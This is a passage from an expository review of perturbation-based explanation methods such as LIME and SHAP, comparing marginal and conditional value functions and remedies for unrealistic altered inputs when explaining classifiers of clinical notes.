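Another reason for caution about the 47 percent is that RoBERTa's predicted label never changed on any of the three datasets, even though some of the edits deleted a fifth of the words. This is surprising, because a sentiment classifier's label should change at least occasionally when a word like "not" disappears. It would be less surprising if the model's output hardly responded to the text. The leave-one-out scores would then all be tiny and the top word would be largely due to chance, as with the classifier that returns about 0.9 for everything. Zhang and colleagues checked that the older models' explanations were just as unstable when the label stayed the same, but this does not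 rule out the problem, since an unresponsive model's label would also stay the same.

They ran LIME only on BERT, using 180 short film-review texts. The top word changed in 74 percent of cases with LIME and 59 percent with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time, so most of the instability was present without the heavily damaged copies that LIME uses. Those copies may account for some of the remaining 15 percentage points, but so may LIME's random sampling, which leave-one-out does not use.

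## Is an explanation built on unrealistic notes wrong, or does it answer another question?

A critic of unrealistic inputs would object even to a perfectly stable explanation. For a clinical classifier, the argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a prediction about a real note should show how the model treats real notes.
2. LIME and SHAP compute their scores largely from the model's outputs on altered notes that lie off the data manifold.
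3. Training on real notes does not settle how the model responds to such altered notes, so its outputs there are a poor guide to how it treats real ones.
4. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how the model treats real notes.

*LIME-LLM* (2026) makes a version of this argument for text and calls it "the manifold problem". In its example, LIME turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad".

The example is mild, since most sentiment classifiers would probably still call "movie bad" negative, and for the right reason. The word-count model also treats fragments and complete notes alike. Whether altered notes mislead therefore depends on the model and has to be checked. The deeper disagreement is over what an explanation should show, because some researchers want to know what a program does with an input even if that input could never occur.

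### Two ways to fill in what is missing

The most developed case for the manifold argument comes from Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. They compare two value functions. Write S for the known features, R for the rest, x for the record being explained and x′ for another record from the data:

marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, x′_R) over all records x′

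conditional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, x′_R) over only those records x′ that match x on S

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the conditional rule and give the marginal rule as one approximation to it. In a clinical note, the marginal rule keeps the known words and fills the other positions with text from any note in the hospital, perhaps one about a broken hip. Frye and colleagues call the conditional rule on-manifold and the marginal rule off-manifold, because the marginal rule splices records together. SHAP's text masker follows neither rule exactly, but like the marginal rule, it does not account for what the known words imply about the missing ones.

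Real data usually satisfy constraints. If n features vary in only d independent ways, there are n − d equations that every real record obeys. Frye and colleagues point out that anyone can add such a constraint to a model's inputs without changing a single prediction on real data. Take "ureteral" and "stent", the two words that never occur apart. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the respective word is present and 0 if it is absent, so that x₂ − x₁ = 0 in every real note. Now consider the models

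f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + k(x₂ − x₁)

for any number k. They all make the same prediction on every real note. If half of all notes contain the pair, the marginal scores in a note that has it are (1 − k)/2 for "ureteral" and k/2 for "stent". With k = 0, "ureteral" gets all the credit. With k = 3, it gets −1 and "stent" gets +1.5. The conditional scores are ¼ and ¼ for every k.

No test on real notes could tell these models apart, yet their marginal explanations disagree even about the direction of a word's effect.

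### A hidden attribute and some invented outliers

Frye and colleagues showed that this can happen in a trained network. They used records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Then they trained the network further, penalizing any change in its output when the recorded sex was switched. The new model agreed with the old one on 98.5 percent of the data and was just as accurate. Its average marginal score for sex across the dataset was zero, but the two models had similar conditional scores.

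The second model had stopped responding to the field for sex, although they read the zero as a failure to detect bias. It presumably got much the same information from other fields, such as the one that records whether someone is a husband or a wife. The marginal score is therefore correct for an auditor checking whether the model responds to the field, but dangerously misleading for one checking whether men and women get different predictions.

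Frye and colleagues' second experiment has a known right answer. They generated 10,000 artificial records of 20 numbers each. In 99 percent of them, all 20 numbers were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1 percent, the outliers, the first five numbers were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly. An explanation of an outlier counted as correct if those five numbers got the five highest scores. Marginal explanations were wrong in a quarter of cases when there was almost no noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

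The errors arise because splicing creates outliers. If we keep some numbers from a record whose hidden value is 1 and fill in the rest from a record whose hidden value is 0, the result mixes zeros and ones, and the detector flags it. This output seems reasonable because the spliced record breaks the usual pattern, although Frye and colleagues describe it as uncontrolled behaviour off the manifold. However, the spliced record is different from the one being explained, just as deleting "No" from "No sepsis" produces a different note.

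Outlier detection is also an especially hard test for the marginal rule, because the task is to detect broken correlations and splicing creates them. The error rates would probably be lower for a classifier that mostly adds up separate pieces of evidence, so they can't be applied to clinical notes.

### What a manifold of notes could be

In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth surface on which every point has neighbours arbitrarily close by. Text has no such neighbours, since there is no word halfway between "stent" and "sepsis". *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) instead assumed that the numbers a language model computes from a text lie near a low-dimensional surface, and trained a generative model to approximate that surface. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) ran statistical tests of a related assumption about the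 numbers that represent single tokens, and rejected it for many tokens in several language models, including Mistral 7B. The second paper does not refute the first, because it studied isolated tokens rather than whole texts in context, but it suggests caution about taking the idea of a surface literally.

The argument about explanations doesn't require the manifold to be a smooth surface, only that some inputs be much more probable than others. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) defines the manifold this way, as all inputs whose probability density exceeds a threshold ε, or alternatively sets the threshold so that the region contains a chosen share of the data, such as 99.9 percent. Either way, someone has to choose the cut-off, and being off the manifold becomes a matter of degree. Deleting one "and" moves a note much less than reducing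 it to a single word does.

Raw probability would be a poor measure of how realistic a note is, though, because it falls with every added word. If each word has a probability of one in ten given the words before it, a 20-word note has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and a 1,000-word summary 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A fixed threshold could then accept short nonsense and reject every real discharge summary. An average per word would be fairer, but it can barely change when a single "No" is missing.

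The region also depends on whose notes count as real. The chest-pain note that Miok and colleagues wrote is ordinary in a cardiology ward but unusual among kidney-stone patients.

### To learn what a program uses, change its inputs

Janzing and colleagues reject the demand for realistic inputs altogether. They distinguish the features of the real object from the inputs to the algorithm, such as a patient's infection from the string "sepsis" in a text file. Infection, fever and antibiotics are causally connected in the patient, but each input to the program is a cause of the output, and we can change one without changing the others. Deleting "antibiotics" while leaving "fever" in place is an experiment on the program and makes no claim about how a patient could be ill. Experimenters learn about causes by producing combinations that do not occur on their own.

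In causal inference, setting an input to a value is an intervention, written do(X = x), and differs from observing that value. If we observe "stent" in a note, we also learn that "ureteral" is probably there, but if we type "stent" into the file ourselves, we learn nothing about the other words, so they should keep the distribution they had. The correct calculation is therefore to average over the unconditional distribution of the remaining inputs, which is the marginal rule. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right and their definition was wrong.

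Their main example is the program f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which never uses x₂. The two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. For an input where both are 1, the value functions are:

| Known inputs | Conditional v | Marginal v |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | ½ |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional rule, the Shapley value of x₂ is ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼. x₂ gets credit even though the program doesn't use it, because knowing x₂ is enough to know x₁. Under the marginal rule, x₂ gets 0 because it adds nothing whether it comes before or after x₁, and x₁ gets ½. A nonzero conditional score is therefore not evidence that the program uses a feature.

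This is a strong reply, because many people want to know what the program uses, but the experiments that accompany it are weaker. Janzing and colleagues fitted linear models, for instance to measurements from smartphones, and found that marginal scores came closer to the true contributions. They defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what the marginal rule computes for a linear model. A linear model also applies the same formula everywhere, so it cannot behave unexpectedly off the manifold. The outlier experiment has the opposite bias, because it took the correct answer from the way the data were generated.

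Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, sides with Janzing and colleagues and argues that the conditional rule treats correlation as causation. With two correlated features, the rule's scores equal the average of the scores under two causal assumptions, that the first feature drives the second and that the second drives the first. Rozenfeld concedes that the marginal rule can produce impossible records, such as a child under 16 with a driver's licence, but calls this a practical problem that researchers can often at least partly remedy. That may be fair for a linear credit model, but unrealistic inputs may be the main problem when a neural network receives ten scattered words of a discharge summary.

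*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the marginal rule dominates recent research and the most widely used software packages. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that it is now the default in SHAP's explainer for tree models. But the conditional rule is still used. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) presents the same f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ example but still mostly uses conditional values.

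Readers may also find less realistic methods easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws each missing feature separately, which breaks even more correlations than the ordinary marginal rule. The ratings do not show whether the analysts understood the model correctly.

### What readers think the scores mean

Hase and colleagues also object to unrealistic inputs, but they reject the common argument that when a model's confidence falls after words are removed, we can't tell whether the lost information or the strangeness of the text caused the fall. They say that for a single trained model "there is no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence", because replacing the words changed the output. The model might have answered differently if it had been trained on such texts, but it would then have been a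 different model.

Hase and colleagues argue that the scores are "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is socially misaligned when people expect it to convey one kind of information and it conveys another. Hase and colleagues suggest that people expect a word's score to reflect how the model has learned to treat that word as evidence. But when the altered inputs are unlike the training data, the score also reflects design choices and the model's random starting state.

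The phrase "ureteral stent" illustrates this. Suppose a classifier adds up word weights and learns by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error. Each training note changes the weight of every word it contains by the same amount. Because "ureteral" and "stent" appear in exactly the same notes, the difference between their weights never changes. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, and the total that best fits the data is 1.0, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. Swapping the starting weights swaps the final ones. Two hospitals with the same data could therefore have classifiers that agree on every real note but rank the two words in opposite order, because their random starting weights differed.

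Real starting weights are usually small, so the effect would be slight in such a simple model. A common training setting that pulls weights towards zero would also gradually even out the split, but that too is the developer's choice rather than something the model learned from patients. Large networks have far more combinations of weights that the training data leave undetermined.

This argument is compatible with the reply from Janzing and colleagues. Deleting "stent" does lower the first classifier's output, and the size of that drop does depend on an accident. The scores can describe the program accurately and still mislead a reader who takes them as a record of what it learned.

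The strength of this argument depends on two things that Hase and colleagues did not measure. The first is what people expect from an explanation. The paper describes what a typical person would expect after hearing the usual account of these methods, and acknowledges that different groups may interpret the scores differently. A developer debugging the one classifier running in a hospital may also care about behavior that arose by chance in training. The second is how much more chance affects explanations built on altered notes than predictions on real notes, which also vary with the random starting point. Researchers could estimate this by training a clinical classifier from several random starting points, checking that the versions agree on real notes, and comparing their word scores.

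### Two compromises and their price

Taufiq and colleagues try to keep the intervention and drop the unrealistic inputs. Two of the three had worked with Janzing on the earlier paper. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses the value function

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z ]

where E stands for the average and Z is the region that counts as realistic. The explainer splices records together as the marginal rule requires, discards those that fall outside Z, and averages the rest.

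One test of ManifoldShap used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a function that equals x₁ and ignores x₂. The conditional rule ranked x₂ first for more than 30 percent of records, while ManifoldShap did so for 4 percent. A second test changed the function only outside a region meant to hold 99.9 percent of the data. The marginal rule then ranked x₂ first for more than half of the records, compared with about 10 percent for ManifoldShap.

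Limiting the explanation to inputs in Z loses some of the causal accuracy that motivated the marginal rule. A larger Z brings the scores closer to the marginal ones but lets in more strange inputs. Taufiq and colleagues warn that the loss is most evident when realistic inputs are sparse, and text is an extreme case. If two words always occur together, every note with only one of them lies outside Z. Only notes with both or neither remain, so each word gets ¼, as under the conditional rule, even if the program ignores one of them. The method can also be impractical, because if only one splice in a million reads like a note, the explainer has to generate about a million to get one it can use.

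Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, discount unrealistic inputs instead of discarding them. They multiply the model's output by the probability density p of the input:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R) × p(x_S, x′_R)

Here x′ is a fixed baseline record. An input that almost never occurs contributes almost nothing, whatever the model returns for it. Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function satisfying a set of conditions they consider natural, including robustness to model changes where data are rare.

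They also argue that the conditional rule is less robust than its supporters believe. If the known features are an unusual combination, every record that matches them is rare, and the average depends on the model's behaviour in a region with little data. In their census experiment, they trained a biased model further so that its dependence on sex reversed off the manifold, while its predictions stayed the same for over 99 percent of test records. The marginal score for sex turned negative, the conditional scores fell by more than half, and the new method's scores fell only slightly. Part of the fall in the conditional scores may come from the approximations needed to compute them.

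But the new method explains the product of f and p rather than the model f. Taufiq and colleagues give a counterexample. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent with standard normal distributions, so that their joint density p is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), and let the model be f = exp(x₁²/2). The x₁ terms cancel in the product, so the method attributes everything to x₂, which the model ignores, and gives a score of zero to x₁, the only feature the model uses.

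In clinical text, the same flaw would give words credit for making a note realistic. Even if a classifier returns 0.9 for every note, its output multiplied by p changes whenever replacing a word makes the text less probable, so "and" could receive a score despite having no effect on the classifier's output.

### What the program reacts to and what supports the prediction

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sums up the dispute as two questions. The marginal rule shows how the prediction would change if a feature were forced to a baseline value, while the conditional rule shows how the expected prediction changes once the feature is observed. Chen and colleagues found that each rule does better at its own task. Using a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one after another, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking.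 They also used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it gave some credit to relevant genes that the model did not use in favour of correlated ones.

A hospital developer who wants to know which words a model reacts to needs to change the text and observe the output, and an unrealistic note is a legitimate input for that test. To find out whether a mortality model relies on the heading of a palliative-care template, for example, the developer should delete the heading and check whether the prediction changes. However, the result describes only the model's reaction to the texts that the explainer chose. A developer who cares about ordinary use should favour small changes that leave a believable note, as deleting a heading often does.

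Unrealistic notes become relevant when the notes the classifier receives may change. If it moves to a hospital where doctors routinely write "stent" without "ureteral", it will see a pattern that never occurred in training. The way it splits weight between the two words made no difference before, but now affects real predictions.

A doctor is more likely to ask, "Which findings in this patient support the prediction?" This question is about findings, and a single finding can take more than one word, as "No sepsis" does. A doctor who asks it also assumes that findings go together, so the conditional rule fits it better. Chen and colleagues trained a model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, without giving it body mass index. The conditional rule still credited body mass index, because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. That result is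 false as a description of the model, but defensible as a description of which facts about a person go with the predicted risk.

The two rules can even disagree about direction. Frye and colleagues suggest a case in which sicker patients get more intensive treatment and die more often, although treatment lowers mortality among equally sick patients. With invented numbers, suppose a model's predicted risk of death is

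0.1 + 0.5 × severe − 0.1 × intensive

Half the patients are severely ill, and 90 percent of them get intensive treatment, compared with 10 percent of the others. For a severely ill patient who gets the treatment, the model predicts 0.50, while its average prediction is 0.30. The marginal rule gives the treatment a score of −0.05, because the model lowers its prediction when a patient is treated. The conditional rule gives it +0.07, because the treatment is a sign of severe illness. A doctor who read the positive score as a reason to withhold treatment would make a serious mistake. The negative score doesn't prove that the treatment works, since it reflects only how the model calculates its prediction.

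The conditional rule can also make a bad model look medically sensible. Suppose the mortality model responds only to the palliative-care heading, and the heading appears in exactly the notes that mention metastatic cancer. The rule would divide the credit equally between the heading and "metastatic". The doctor would see a plausible medical reason for the prediction, and the developer would see only half of the model's reliance on the heading.

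It is also hard to apply to notes directly. In a collection of 467 summaries, a few known words may match only the note being explained, and any words added after that get no credit. A misspelling that occurs in no other summary identifies the note immediately, so it would tend to get more credit than an ordinary word even if the classifier ignored it. To avoid this, the explainer has to estimate what other notes with the same words might have contained.

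LIME and SHAP's text masker do not make that estimate in their standard form. Their scores measure how the classifier's output changes when words are deleted or masked, which is closer to the developer's question. Showing those scores to a doctor under a heading such as "findings that support this prediction" mislabels them, even when the classifier gives sensible predictions for every fragment.

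## Can the altered notes be made realistic, or the model be prepared for them?

Even a developer who only wants to know which words a classifier reacts to has reason to distrust its predictions on nonsensical text. The developer can prepare the classifier by training it on damaged notes or correcting its confidence on them, or can change the explainer so that it damages the notes less. Researchers have tried both approaches, but mostly on film reviews, images and tables.

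### What to put in the gap

The easiest change is to the replacement rule. Hase and colleagues compared five rules by removing the same random words under each and measuring how much accuracy a classifier lost. They trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on two datasets, one of film-review sentences and one of sentence pairs, and removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens.

The two best rules were replacing each removed word with the mask token and leaving the words in place but stopping the network from using them. Deleting words, as LIME does by default, lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.7 points more than the best rule did. Replacing each word's numerical representation with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more. Averaging over substitutes suggested by a language model was regularly more than 10 points behind the best rule.

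Hase and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy as a sign that the altered text is unfamiliar to the model. That is reasonable when they compare masks with zeros, since both remove the same words and add none. It is less convincing for the substitutes, which add content. If a language model turns "No sepsis" into "Severe sepsis", a good classifier should change its answer even if the text looks familiar.

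Masking words instead of deleting them requires no retraining, only a classifier with a mask token and an explainer that can pass that token to the classifier. The gain on a discharge summary is hard to predict from results on texts of about 20 tokens.

### Training on damaged notes

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to train the classifier on damaged texts as well as intact ones. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens and has the same label as the original. The entropy training that Feng and colleagues tried rewards the classifier for being uncertain about reduced inputs. Hase and colleagues' method instead trains it to predict the correct label from the remaining words, so it can learn how strongly those words indicate the label.

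On sentence pairs, BERT classifiers trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged inputs than classifiers trained normally, and the differences between replacement rules almost disappeared. Their accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

With enough data, this training also pushes the classifier's output for a masked note towards the share of patients who stayed long among all those whose notes contain the visible words. That output then approximates the conditional value function, so the developer's question and the doctor's question get more similar answers.

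The usual tests of explanations often gave worse results after the training. In one deletion test, comprehensiveness, a larger fall in confidence is better. LIME's comprehensiveness dropped on all five datasets in the main results, for example from 52 to 36 points on one set of yes-or-no questions. Sufficiency measures the fall in confidence when only the top-ranked words remain, so lower is better. LIME's sufficiency got clearly worse on the sentence pairs, rising from 20 to 27 points, and changed little or improved elsewhere.

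Hase and colleagues interpret this as the removal of an artefact. They argue that when a model has never seen damaged inputs, it is easier to find sets of words that push its confidence to 0 or 1, which makes the explanation look better than it is. But the retrained model may also work differently. A classifier trained to predict from a tenth of the words learns to use whatever clues are left, so removing the words it relies on most should harm its predictions less. The scores alone don't distinguish between these two interpretations.

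For a hospital, the main drawback is that the retrained classifier is a new model. Its explanations do not apply to the old model's predictions, so the hospital would have to validate and deploy the replacement. Each batch is twice as large, which roughly doubles the computing time. 467 summaries would also be too few to confirm that the loss of accuracy is small.

The altered copies used in training should also match the explainer's copies in how many words they have lost. Hase and colleagues added only copies that had lost at least half their tokens. For a 20-word note, LIME puts about 84 percent of its weight on copies that have lost half their words or fewer, so a hospital that uses LIME should add lightly damaged copies too.

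Hase and colleagues consider deletion acceptable once a classifier has had this training, but I would avoid it for clinical notes. Deleting "No" from the invented note pairs "sepsis" with the outcome of a patient who did not have it. Training on many such copies could make the classifier worse at telling sepsis from its negation in real notes. Masking "No" is safer, because the classifier can learn that a masked word before "sepsis" is often a negation.

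### Building the mask into a language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, prepare the model much earlier. They train their language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked text, and vary the share of masked tokens from none to all. To score an input word, they replace it with a mask, as in training, and measure the change in the output.

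They set two conditions for a faithful score. It must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input, and the changed input must be of a kind included in the model's training data. They argue that SHAP's usual replacements fail the second condition because an ordinary model isn't trained on inputs altered with zeros, random tokens or arbitrary masks.

Steerling-8B was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score was within roughly 10 percent of those of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. A hospital would not repeat that training to explain a length-of-stay prediction, but it could adapt such a model to its own notes.

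The adaptation might undo some of the preparation. BERT also learns to fill in masks during pretraining, but in experiments by Hase and colleagues, ordinary BERT classifiers handled damaged inputs much worse than classifiers whose task training had included such inputs. A model pretrained with every degree of masking may hold up better than BERT, which is pretrained with only 15 percent of tokens hidden. Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees when masking is used only during adaptation. Using masked notes at both stages is probably safest.

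### Correcting the confidence

A hospital that has bought a classifier and can only query it cannot retrain it. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker and colleagues adjust the model's probabilities instead. Their method, ReCalX, divides the softmax inputs by a temperature T. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With two classes, T = 2 turns 0.90 into 0.75, and T = 4 turns it into 0.63.

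Ordinary temperature scaling fits one temperature to intact inputs. ReCalX fits a separate one for each range of masking (0 to 10 percent of features hidden, 10 to 20 percent, and so on). For each range, the researchers took 200 examples with known outcomes, made ten altered copies of each, and chose the temperature that made the predicted probabilities fit the outcomes best. The explainer then applies the temperature for the share of features it has hidden.

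Their case for doing this rests on a theorem about global importance, meaning how much a set of features S improves predictions across all patients. They measure the improvement by the drop in cross-entropy, the usual training loss, compared with a prediction from which every feature is hidden. It splits into three parts:

improvement from S = baseline bias + information − calibration error

The baseline bias is the distance between the fully masked prediction and the true share of each outcome. The information is how much the model's output reduces uncertainty about the outcome when only S is visible. The calibration error is how far those outputs are from the true frequencies. If the model is perfectly calibrated at every level of masking, only the information term remains.

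Suppose half of all patients stay long, the classifier correctly gives an empty note 0.50, and half the notes contain "stent". Of the patients whose notes contain the word, 70 percent stay long, compared with 30 percent of the others. If the classifier is given only whether "stent" is present, and predicts 0.95 when it is and 0.05 when it isn't, the word carries 0.08 nats of information about length of stay but the calibration error is 0.32 nats. The word's measured importance is the difference, −0.24, as if knowing it made predictions worse. Temperature scaling with a temperature of about 3.5 changes 0.95 to 0.70 and 0.05 to 0.30, which removes the calibration error and raises the importance to +0.08.

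Calibration error distorts the comparison between words only if it varies with which words are hidden. For the classifier that always returns 0.9 when half of all patients stay long, the error is the same everywhere, so the baseline bias and the calibration error, both 0.51, cancel out.

A second theorem concerns explanations of single predictions, which is what a doctor would see. It compares the actual scores with those the model would get if it were perfectly calibrated under masking. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the two sets is at most

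2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 ln(1/δ))

For δ = 0.05, the second term is about 4.9. A Shapley value of a probability lies between −1 and 1, so the squared difference between two such values is at most 4. Better calibration does not shrink the second term, so even with zero calibration error the bound rules out no pair of explanations. It falls below 4 only if δ is above about 0.135. The theorem therefore gives no real assurance about an individual note, and evidence for ReCalX on single predictions has to come from experiments.

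ReCalX's results are good, though none involve text. It cut the largest calibration error by 7 to 92 percent on tabular data and by 80 to 97 percent on images. Ordinary temperature scaling sometimes increased this error. For one image model, it raised the error from 0.262 to 0.306, while ReCalX lowered it to 0.008.

ReCalX also changed the explanations. On electricity price data, removing the three features that SHAP ranked highest and retraining the model raised its loss by 24 percent without ReCalX and by 33 percent with it. This test measures how informative the removed features are about the outcome, and they may not be the ones the original model relied on. LIME and Kernel SHAP also became less sensitive to tiny changes in images.

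A temperature can't correct every error, because it never changes which class has the highest probability. Suppose a mortality model gives an empty note a 0.90 probability of death, when 10 percent of patients die in hospital. Even a very high temperature lowers that prediction only to 0.50. Decker and colleagues consider this limit an advantage because the corrected model keeps its original decisions.

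MCal, the correction that Sridhar and colleagues propose, can move a prediction from one class to another. It replaces the model's outputs z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's original prediction on the intact one. It can therefore counteract a drift such as the one towards "healthy" on their brain scans, and fitting it requires no known outcomes. The fit has no false optima where the software could get stuck. Two classes require estimating only six numbers, but 50 classes require 2,550, and a small collection of notes could easily produce poor estimates of that many. Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on medical exam questions, images and tables, but only on the brain scans did they check whether it improved LIME and SHAP.

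For clinical notes, ReCalX would take about 20,000 runs of the classifier at ten levels of masking, done once for each model and replacement rule. That is a modest amount of computation, but ReCalX would also need 200 spare summaries. Those would have been hard to find in the kidney-stone study, where a fifth of the collection is only 93.

The correction also changes what the scores describe. A note might contain so many clues that the classifier still returns 0.90 with half the words masked. If most other notes become hard to classify at that level of masking, the fitted temperature might be 2, and ReCalX would lower this note's probability to 0.75 as well. The explanation would then credit every word, including "and", with part of a drop that the original classifier never produced. The ranking survives here because every word's score rises by the same amount. But the scores now partly reflect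 how much evidence a half-masked note usually contains, so a developer who wants to know what the classifier itself does should also look at the uncorrected scores.

### Fluent substitutes can restore or invent a finding

The alternative is to make the altered notes more realistic. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) proposed filling each gap with words that a language model considers likely. Its premise was that neural networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so deleting a word could lower the prediction for reasons unrelated to that word. This is almost the reverse of the worry that models make confident predictions on nonsensical text.

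Input marginalization hides one word, asks BERT for candidates, runs the classifier with each candidate in the gap, and averages the results according to how likely BERT considers each one. The word's score is the difference between the original prediction and this average. The original method takes the difference in log-odds, but plain probabilities are easier to follow. With invented figures, hiding "No" in the note about the kidney stone might give:

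| Word before "sepsis" | Language model's probability | Classifier's probability of a long stay |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Possible | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Severe | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The average is 0.81, so "No" gets a score of −0.01. The language model has mostly put the deleted word back, which hardly tests the classifier. If we leave "No" out of the candidates, the average rises to 0.91 and the score becomes −0.11, but every altered note then describes a patient with suspected or severe sepsis.

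Hiding "sepsis" instead leaves "No ▢", which is likely to be filled with another finding that doctors often rule out. "No hydronephrosis" would add a new claim about the scan, and "No fever" would contradict the note's first sentence. Both are fluent, so a grammar check would pass them.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that when BERT filled in a deleted word, it restored the original about 49, 60 and 65 percent of the time on three datasets, usually with high confidence. In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT can predict each word almost with certainty from the other two, so each gets a score near zero however the classifier uses it. The scores stayed near zero even when the researchers replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers. Clinical notes are full of stock phrases and templates, so the problem may be worse there.

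Pham and colleagues call this a theoretical flaw. Under the conditional value function, though, zero is the correct score for what "hot" adds once "air balloons" is known. The problem comes from measuring only what a word adds when it is added last. Shapley values also count the cases in which "hot" is added first, which is why "ureteral" and "stent" each got a quarter of the credit earlier instead of none. Combining substitutes with a full Shapley calculation would fix this flaw but take much more computation.

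There is only weak evidence that replacing single words with substitutes works better than deleting them. Input marginalization, which uses substitutes, beat deletion when the test replaced the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions, but lost when the test deleted them. Pham and colleagues conclude that such tests favour whichever explainer alters the text in the same way. Any deletion test of LIME may therefore favour it, because LIME also deletes words.

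They therefore also removed the top-ranked words from the training data and retrained the classifier. When they removed a tenth of the words, accuracy fell to 74.6 percent with the ranking from plain deletion and 76.2 percent with the one from input marginalization, compared with 89.2 percent for random words. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking, so deletion did slightly better. The other comparisons showed no significant difference.

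Deleting one word lowered accuracy by only one to five points on the three datasets, whereas LIME's altered copies lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Some of that larger fall must come from lost information, but realistic text clearly has more room to help LIME. When Pham and colleagues filled LIME's gaps with BERT's top suggestions, its explanations did slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests. However, they did not agree more closely with the words people had highlighted as important, which is a test of plausibility.

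For a summary with 400 distinct words, a language model would have to fill in half of the average copy. For 5,000 copies, filling all the gaps at once takes 5,000 extra runs, while filling them one by one, so that each prediction can use the previous ones, takes about a million. Pham and colleagues found little difference between the two methods on short texts, but consistency matters more in a long summary.

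The closest clinical comparison, the study of diagnosis codes by Stremmel and colleagues, did not favour substitutes over plain masks either.

### Small steps off the manifold

*EMaP* (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2025) uses the data manifold to choose how to alter an input, but moves the altered inputs slightly off the manifold, at right angles to it. It first learns a low-dimensional approximation of the data. It then fits a flat surface to the data around the input being explained, and does the same around some examples from each class. Finally, it adds a little random noise after removing the part that runs along the surface.

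One reason is that such steps preserve the overall shape of the data better than steps of the same size along the surface. The other is a geometric version of the "ureteral" and "stent" problem. If all the data lie on a line, moving along it shows where the classifier changes its answer, but the explainer has to step off the line to find the angle at which the classifier's boundary crosses it. Vu and colleagues accept unrealistic inputs for the same reason as Janzing and colleagues, but keep them very close to real ones.

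On four collections of product reviews, LIME recovered more of the words that the classifier really used when EMaP generated the alterations. However, the classifier was a logistic regression on 1,000 numerical features, so its predictions could not become erratic far from its training data. The noise was about 0.001. Adding such a small fraction to the count for "stent" produces a list of numbers that no one could read as a note and no text classifier could accept as input.

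A hospital could apply the idea to the numbers inside a neural network if it had access to them. With steps this small, the result would be close to that of a gradient method, which may be a poor guide to what happens when a finding is absent. Vu and colleagues see the main limitation as finding a correct low-dimensional description of complex data, and discharge summaries are a hard case. Computing time is not the obstacle, since EMaP took about 1.5 seconds per image explanation, roughly twice as long as LIME, plus about four minutes of preparation.

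### Removing whole findings

Much of the damage in LIME's copies comes from treating each word as a separate feature. If the unit is a medical finding, the invented note has about seven: fever, flank pain, the obstructing stone, no sepsis, the ureteral stent, antibiotics and stable vitals. Seven findings give only 128 combinations, so software could run all of them and compute exact Shapley values. Without fever, antibiotics and the remark about sepsis, the note reads:

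> Patient admitted with flank pain. CT shows obstructing kidney stone. Plan ureteral stent. Vitals stable.

A doctor could have written that. "No" and "sepsis" always stay together, so no altered note reverses the diagnosis by accident. The score is also easier to check. The word-count model from earlier would give the whole phrase "No sepsis" a positive score, and a doctor would see at once that the model was flawed.

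Removing whole phrases still leaves problems. Removing the stone but keeping the stent gives a grammatical note about a patient with no apparent reason for the procedure, and "CT shows" must be removed with the stone. A long summary might contain 60 findings, which is still too many to test in every combination. The software must also identify the phrases and their negations correctly, and the dictionary tool that Wu and colleagues used shows how easily that goes wrong. If the hidden cause of a prediction is a template heading or a redaction mark, a list of only medical findings would miss it, so the remaining text needs a score too.

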